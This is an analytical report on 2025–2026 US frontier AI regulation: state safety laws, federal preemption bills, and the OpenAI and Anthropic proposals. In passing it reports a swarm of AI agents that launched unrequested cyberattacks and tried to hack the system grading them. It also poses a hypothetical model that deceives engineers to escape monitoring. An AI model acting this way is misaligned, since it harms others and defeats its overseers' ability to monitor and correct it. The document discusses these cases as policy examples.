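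A spokesperson told WIRED at the time that OpenAI supported the approach of Illinois's SB 3444 because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology. But in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it promoted consistent safety rules, and that it had not commented on the safe harbor. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published the testimony and reported that the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

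Niedermeyer's distinction doesn't fit the bill's text. Developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the liability shield, so without the shield there would have been almost nothing left to support. The bill also let a developer qualify by following the EU code or making an agreement with a federal agency, the same two options Lehane had proposed to Newsom. Together with the sponsor's remark, this is strong evidence that OpenAI helped shape the bill, though it doesn't prove that the company wrote the shield.

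Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a competing bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune. SB 3261 would have required safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Its provisions on catastrophic risk became SB 315, which creates no new right for private individuals to sue.

### Illinois: the audit law

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 before the votes. This was a large change for OpenAI, which in 2024 had told Wiener to leave frontier models to the federal government. OpenAI's Niedermeyer told senators that Illinois, California and New York could together "help create a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes or simply be responding to the anger over SB 3444.

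Several technology trade groups fought the bill. According to Dougherty, TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection was fair, since AI safety auditing barely exists as a profession. The Act asks for generally accepted auditing standards and technical expertise, but no official body certifies AI safety auditors.

The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to CNHI. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the coalition, said of the threshold that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI, which is a reason to raise the threshold later rather than to drop audits.

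Lawmakers amended the bill in May after requests from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that also sponsored SB 53. The amendments moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, clarified who could act as an auditor and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. CNHI names the four together, so it is unclear whether the delay was Anthropic's idea. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House passed it unanimously. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC that had opposed Bores, announced its support only after those votes, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

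An auditor, who cannot have a financial stake in the developer, will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has followed its framework. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor does not assess whether the framework makes the developer's models safe. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. Amodei had warned of the same weakness in 2024.

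### Why the modest versions passed

CSIS compared six state bills, the EU code and two voluntary frameworks, and found that the strictest proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law. The requirement to be able to shut models down was dropped after SB 1047, and the ban on releasing high-risk models was removed from RAISE. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", as later bills quickly moved toward text that had already passed.

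One interpretation is that companies accept laws that place little burden on them. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The provisions that were removed would have required more, including outside checks, a limit on what developers could release and fines large enough to matter to them. Even with SB 315, Transformer took the endorsements as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect compliance to be onerous. On this view, their support for transparency laws is little indication of how much regulation they would tolerate.

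The other interpretation is that legislators sensibly began with measures they knew companies could carry out. Making a voluntary practice law still adds something, because companies can then no longer legally abandon it. SB 53's findings also describe developers' reporting as inconsistent and insufficient. CSIS adds that many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups worked on the American bills and the EU code, so some of the similarity reflects shared learning as well as lobbying. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Capitol News Illinois that with SB 315 lawmakers had chosen "incremental progress" based on what they thought was politically achievable.

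Feasible practices may still be ineffective. CSIS cites one assessment in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In another, the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold it. The clause deleted from RAISE would have prohibited the release of a model in New York if it posed too high a risk.

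The votes also suggest that legislators wanted more than modest rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. New York's passed RAISE with fines ten times higher than those in the final law, but Hochul rewrote it. In Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker was willing to sign an audit requirement, legislators kept it and the two leading developers supported it. The failure of stricter rules in California and New York is therefore better evidence of what the two governors would accept, under pressure from industry, than of what legislators thought would work.

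Illinois is the best evidence for the incremental view because it adopted the model two other states had used and added the audits both had dropped. States can keep building on each other's laws this way only if Congress does not set a federal ceiling on what they can require.

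## The attempt to override state AI laws

In May 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted their transparency laws, House Republicans proposed to stop all states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Congress rejected that plan and another attempt later that year. By 2026 most of the argument was over which federal rules should replace state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts, because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The main clause barred any state or local law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", whether or not the law conflicted with federal law (Hung, 2026).

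The moratorium would have exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, and laws that make AI easier to use. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced the remaining state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

The House passed the budget bill by one vote. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to broadband grants to satisfy the budget rules, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and protect some child safety laws. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* describes the deleted text as the five-year version, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI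 Goes Federal* (2026) describes it as a ten-year moratorium.

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to delete the clause after the deal collapsed, so the vote shows that this proposal had lost support, not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

### Where the companies stood on the moratorium

Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws while its outcome was still in doubt. In a *New York Times* opinion article of 5 June 2025, Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was changing too quickly for a ten-year freeze and that the bill would stop states from acting while creating no national policy. He asked for a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and accepted that such a law could then supersede state laws.

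OpenAI's position was less definite. At the Senate hearing in May, days before the House committee acted, Sam Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. The moratorium contained no such framework, so his testimony wasn't an endorsement of it. But in March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws.

Google and Meta had made similar requests to the White House. Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to take over the regulation of model development and let states punish harmful uses.

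In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. This is weaker evidence than a signed letter, but it is consistent with what Google and Meta had requested in writing. Microsoft's Brad Smith had warned senators about state preapproval requirements. But Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and a signatory of the 2023 extinction statement, publicly criticized the proposed moratorium that June and said regulation could help the technology advance.

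### The defense bill

In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to try again, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes the effort's backers as a powerful coalition of technology companies, supported by White House AI chief David Sacks. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision.

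Neither chamber's version of the bill had included preemption, and Scalise published no text. MacKenzie made both points in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the plan. Without a text, outsiders could not tell whether the plan included federal safety rules, and could not hold a company to a position on it.

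Legislators also feared that blocking state AI laws before creating a national framework would let deepfakes and AI-assisted scams spread unchecked, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. By 5 December the White House was again considering an executive order it had floated in November, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

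### What the executive order could do

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Its main instructions were:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list state laws it considered onerous and deny those states some of the money left over from a broadband program.
- Two regulators, for communications and for trade, would consider whether federal rules could override some state requirements.
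- White House advisers would write a bill for Congress to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

None of this repealed a state law. A state law remains in force until Congress overrides it, an agency issues a conflicting rule under authority from Congress, or a court blocks it. To block a law in court, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that, for example, it violated the right to free speech or placed an excessive burden on interstate trade. An agency can attach new conditions to a grant only where Congress allows it.

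The threat of losing federal funding can still influence a legislature that needs the money. Before Trump signed the order, members of Congress who opposed it warned that it would "coerce states, by threatening federal funding", in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). The threat did not stop the three main safety laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and Illinois enacted its audit law in July.

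The order named one state law as an example, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced it with what Bullock calls "less onerous, more business-friendly requirements". The order may have added to the pressure for the change, but the law had been controversial in Colorado from the beginning.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding software vulnerabilities. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced.

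The draft would have banned state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, it would have written much of the state laws' content into federal law, including requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also have required large developers to hire "independent verification organizations", outside auditors licensed by a federal agency. These auditors would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas auditors in Illinois check only whether a developer follows its own framework.

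Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and override California's requirements on disclosing training data and on watermarking, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thinks judges would have applied the draft more widely, because they tend to look at what a law does, not just what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that only the federal government could. By the same reasoning, a state law on child safety in chatbots might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

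Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current "floor" of state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

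### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that keeps the draft's rules for frontier models and leaves out subjects such as education and layoffs. The bill narrows the preemption to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption clause targets.

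On a plain reading, states could still protect whistleblowers, hold developers liable for negligence or forbid the release of a dangerous model. The section on state law is narrower than the sponsors' earlier, temporary ban, but it has no expiry date.

The bill would also override state law by protecting licensed verification organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where their willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Bullock worries that auditors in Illinois, who are paid by the companies they audit, will compete to be lenient, and that little besides the risk of lawsuits will discourage them. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that deterrent and rely on the government to license good auditors and discipline bad ones.

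In exchange for preemption, the bill gives the federal government powers no state has. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The largest developers would need an assessment from a licensed organization at least every six months.

The bill would also give developers some protection. These emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and they would come with a right to a hearing and an expiry date. This matters because on 12 June the government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public.

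The companies' earlier positions overlap with parts of these bills. Andreessen Horowitz's December 2025 policy roadmap again proposed that the federal government control model development and states control harmful uses. The June draft adopted the same division, but the roadmap did not ask for licensed auditors. Anthropic's own draft bill, made public in October 2026, would also override some state laws. OpenAI had backed the Illinois audit law in May. None of these positions is an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act, and the industry opposition reported in June can't be attributed to particular companies.

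### The Senate draft and the state of the bills

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Cruz was negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms, which came from two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

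This was a big change for Cruz, who had led the Senate effort for the moratorium and, in 2025, invited Altman to condemn requirements for prior government approval. But the negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

| Measure | State laws affected | Federal rules in return | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years and then five | None | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
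| Defense bill proposal, 2025 | No published text | No published text | Left out of the bill |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Discussion draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, with no end date | As above, plus emergency orders | Awaiting revised text |
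| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Duty of care and power to block models | No published text in September |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

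### One reporting duty under three kinds of federal law

People who call for a "federal standard" may want preemption with no federal rules, preemption in exchange for federal rules, or a federal floor that states can exceed. The first could eliminate the duty to report serious incidents under California's SB 53, the second could replace it with a federal requirement, and the third would let California keep it even if it were stricter than the federal rules.

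Suppose a large developer discovers, before releasing a new model, that the model has deceived its engineers to escape monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but nobody is in immediate danger. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to tell California's emergency services office.

| Federal law | Who must hear about it, and when | Could California demand a faster report? |
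|---|---|---|
| None, as now | California, by 16 March | Yes |
| 2025 moratorium | Nobody | No, for the length of the moratorium |
| June 2026 draft | Nobody | No, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, by 4 March | No |
| A floor with the FRONTIER Act's rule | Commerce Department, by 4 March; California, by 16 March | Yes |

The June draft required incident reports within 15 days, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that its list of reportable incidents omitted deception by a model. The draft would have replaced SB 53's reporting duty with a federal one that didn't cover such deception. The FRONTIER Act restored deception to the list and shortened the deadline to 72 hours, so in this example the public would be better protected than under SB 53. But if California later decided that 72 hours was too long, only Congress or federal regulators could shorten the deadline.

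A federal floor would avoid that problem but lead to some duplicate reporting. SB 53 already reduces this by letting California accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule.

Amodei's 2025 article and Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap both fit the middle position. Google, Meta and OpenAI asked for preemption that year without asking for binding federal safety duties in return, so their position was closer to the moratorium. None of the companies asked for a federal floor in the documents discussed here.

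### How much do the state laws conflict?

The usual argument for preemption is that developers can't cope with a "patchwork" of 50 different laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists preventing such a patchwork as an aim of the bill, and Altman had made a similar complaint. Supporters of preemption often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but most bills never become law, and many of these had nothing to do with frontier models.

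The three frontier safety laws share most of their definitions and hardly conflict. Where they differ, a developer can obey all of them by following the strictest. A report filed within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires breaks no law elsewhere. Dealing with each state's forms and officials adds some cost, but it is small for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law suggests that it found this manageable.

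The argument is stronger for state AI laws as a whole. California requires summaries of training data, Texas prohibits developing AI for certain purposes, and other states regulate chatbots for children. These laws mostly cover different subjects rather than conflicting, but a small company still has to find out which ones apply to it. CSIS also found that states disagree on key definitions and scope, and warns that such details have held up legislation before. The laws could diverge further as more states act. The FRONTIER Act would do little about this patchwork, because it mainly preempts the laws that are already most alike.

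A better argument for federal law is that states lack the means to regulate frontier developers well. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan stress that AI risks cross state lines. Bullock adds that the Commerce Department can write and update detailed technical rules, while Illinois must rely on the vague auditing standards in its statute. He cites xAI's safety framework as an example of the weakness of state law, since it satisfies SB 53 despite describing the company's precautions in cursory terms. These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but they do not require Congress to stop states from doing more.

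### The states as a source of rules

Opponents of preemption answer that states have passed laws while Congress has only produced drafts. For frontier safety, this was still true in December 2026. The federal drafts also rely on the states' work. Bullock writes that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

Two governors weakened or vetoed the strictest state bills, and no state can suspend a dangerous model nationwide. A federal law with real powers could therefore protect people better than the current state laws, even if it overrode them.

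Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block the stronger state laws that legislators might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. Congress might then leave its 2026 rules in place indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption addresses part of this objection, since states could still act outside the three listed subjects, but it makes the problem worse within those subjects by dropping the three-year limit. Restoring that limit would give developers one set of rules for now and return the power to the states if Congress failed to renew the preemption.

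## Bills and blueprints written by the developers

In June 2026, eight days apart, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation of frontier AI. Both plans would require outside testing of the most capable models. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had offered the White House only voluntary cooperation. The plans differed on what the government could do about a model that tested badly. Anthropic then turned part of its plan into bill text and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text in October, though the public rarely sees lobbying of this kind.

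### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would rely mainly on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models developers volunteer. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would evaluate each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

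In 2023 Altman wanted tests that a model must pass. The blueprint requires developers to submit their models for testing, but no result can keep a model off the market. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this makes the "mandatory" testing close to advisory. A company that ignored a warning would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, neither of which would undo a biological attack. The deadline makes this worse, because developers get automatic permission once it passes, so the rule would constrain them least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

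OpenAI says it chose the design because evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that there is some value in keeping a government censor from standing between a company and its product. But the blueprint could have let a court stop a release without creating a single censor.

The other duties (published safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection) mostly come from the California, New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt these and then preempt state laws on the same risks, a sequence it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) promoted the idea again in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, after Illinois had enacted its audit law. Khan warns that Congress can override state laws in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop its tests, which could leave a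 period with neither state laws nor federal tests in operation. OpenAI says that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but this meets Khan's objection only if "in place" means that CAISI is ready, not just that the law has passed.

The blueprint leaves much undefined, including which models count as most capable, what a "severe risk" is and how long CAISI would have. It opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which fits OpenAI's testimony in May disowning the Illinois liability shield, but it proposes no standard for deciding when a developer is liable. It also prioritizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, although there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would work out the measurements with the developers. Khan considers this the plan's most lasting source of industry influence, because whoever defines the benchmark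 decides what counts as dangerous.

OpenAI's blueprint departed from the administration's policy by asking for compulsory checks under a civilian agency. An executive order issued the same week set up voluntary checks, and SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks.

### Anthropic's framework

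Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wrote that transparency laws had been the right thing to ask for while the risks were unclear, but that the Mythos model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities had convinced him that governments now needed the power to block or reverse a release.

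The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test for these risks themselves and publish a risk report at least every six months.

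An independent evaluator, given the unredacted report and access to the strongest models, would then check the developer's work and publish its opinion, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are. This review would be more demanding than the Illinois audit, which checks only compliance. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

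The section on blocking models gives Congress a set of options. In one version, an agency could act if a required evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the developer's or evaluator's report found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Optional safeguards against abuse include requiring the agency to go to court and barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If Congress chose the second safeguard, the agency couldn't act against a model its own experts thought dangerous if a properly conducted evaluation had mistakenly found no significant risk.

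| | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before release; certified outside assessors at intervals | The developer, then at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
| Who may block a model | Nobody | A government agency, either directly or through a court |
| State law | Congress preempts laws on the same risks once a federal framework is in place | Congress preempts only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for the specific functions it takes over |
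| Left undefined | Which models are covered, "severe risk", CAISI's deadline, the standard of liability | Which blocking method to use, how evaluators qualify, the size of penalties |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, said preemption should be "surgical". Under the proposed framework, obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from state-law lawsuits. The framework was less strict on incident reports, adopting California's 15-day deadline instead of New York's shorter one.

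Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. About six weeks later, in July, the FRONTIER Act went as far, proposing to let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model without going to court first.

### The bill text

A company risks little by publishing principles, because they aren't text that Congress could enact. Draft clauses are better evidence of what a company would accept as law. Anthropic's draft, which it was still circulating in September, would have worked as follows.

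A developer would hire an outside evaluator to assess its models and practices. The evaluator would certify its own fitness, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

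Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and judged it much weaker. Beside the June framework, it looks like this:

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Certify themselves | Need a federal license |
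| Ground for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Agency or court, as Congress chooses | Federal court | Commerce secretary, for up to 45 days and then renewable periods of 90 |
| State frontier safety laws | Preempted only where a federal law at least as strong takes over the function | Preempted | Preempted on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
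| State power to suspend a model | Preempted only if Congress takes over that function | Removed where the ground is catastrophic risk | Not on the list of preempted subjects |

Anthropic's June framework had allowed for some of the changes in its draft, such as requiring the agency to go to court. Self-certification is harder to reconcile with the framework, in which Anthropic had asked the government to set standards and consider licenses. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk was also enough for the agency to seek a remedy, whereas the draft would require Commerce to prove the danger from the beginning.

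Hashim credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act. It had good provisions on companies' security, and it addressed models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Security matters because a developer's decision about whether to release a model has little effect if someone can steal it first.

### The objections

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, repeated his criticism of the Illinois audit law, saying that without standards, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft contained nothing like the ratings and random assignment Anthropic had suggested in June.

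Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the sponsors of California's SB 53, wrote that this bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. A judge might consider both anyway, since the listed factors included harm to the public. Still, only the developer's lawyers could cite an explicit instruction in their favor.

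Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. This is less certain, because no state frontier law currently lets officials suspend a model for being dangerous. States would mostly lose the chance to pass such a law, along with whatever their courts could do under general law, while the federal government would gain a new procedure. But with the states excluded and Commerce unable to write standards, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, thought a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

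An incident from the summer of 2026 illustrates the problem with the threshold. In a case named after the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal. In September, Amodei (2026) estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By that forecast, the danger was enormous but arguably not yet imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to use this minor incident to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

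### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length and answers it point by point. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the result with a few offices working on the subject. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted.

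Cimino conceded most on preemption. According to Hashim, he called the wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved child safety laws, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law. He also gave a political reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

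He defended the role of the courts. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency orders against unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those involve ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. He pointed out that even workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary restraining order without notice. He thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterward, especially because an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

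Cimino said Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. But California uses those numbers to decide which risks a developer must write about and report. They are much more restrictive when applied to an emergency power, with the word "imminent" added.

### Was Anthropic protecting itself?

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had put its business interests first, while Hashim read the framework as the work of a developer that a "capricious" executive branch had targeted. Hashim's reading is plausible because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and the government forced its Fable 5 model off the market two days after the company published the framework. A company with that experience would want a judge to check the commerce secretary's power over it.

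The safeguard may still be justified whatever the motive, since an administration willing to punish a developer for criticism could misuse a power to block models. But that motive doesn't explain the draft's use of self-certified evaluators, which saves developers trouble without protecting anyone from political retaliation. Cimino also said the draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would stop officials from using those powers against imminent catastrophic risk, so it would protect Anthropic more on this point than the company's own draft would.

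### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied to a critic on X around 6 December. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of the whole post. Amodei wrote that the company should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He said he had not read the draft because it was a quick attempt to put the framework into legal language, not a serious campaign to pass a bill. By contrast, he said, he had spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047.

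The text is good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, though not of Amodei's own views if he never read it. The offices that received it had no reason to think the chief executive would disown any of it. He had also told his team to go ahead, to show that Anthropic was not just posturing in public.

Amodei also defended requiring the government to go through the courts. He argued that agencies with unlimited discretion over releases often become lax because nobody makes them follow a rigorous process, while an agency that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter. That may well be true, but it only supports requiring Commerce to give reasons, not telling the court to disregard the judgment of both Commerce and the evaluator.

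He also claimed that Anthropic had always advocated in private exactly what it published. His own admission about preemption contradicts this, as does the draft's treatment of evaluators. His account of earlier fights is harder to check. He wrote that he had called Newsom to repeat the cautious support for SB 1047 expressed in his letter, that an investor had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright, and that the company had written a stronger early draft that contributed to SB 53. In June he had also listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped pass, although the company had no official position when the legislature first approved it.

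The leak puts Anthropic at a disadvantage in any comparison with OpenAI, whose blueprint came with no bill text against which to check it.

### The essays on pacing

The draft bill contained nothing about slowing AI development, which Amodei had called for in September. Cimino said those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to write them into law.

Amodei said he wrote the September essay because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could misbehave. He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements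 with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

He did not propose a halt to training. He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, meaning how to make AI act as its developers intend. He thought an extra year or two would now be worth a lot.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the essay. Karpf objected that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The essay partly invites this suspicion by promising that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on pace that applies to every developer tends to preserve the leader's position. But Anthropic gained no such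 advantage from the one step it took alone, which was to give outside evaluators access.

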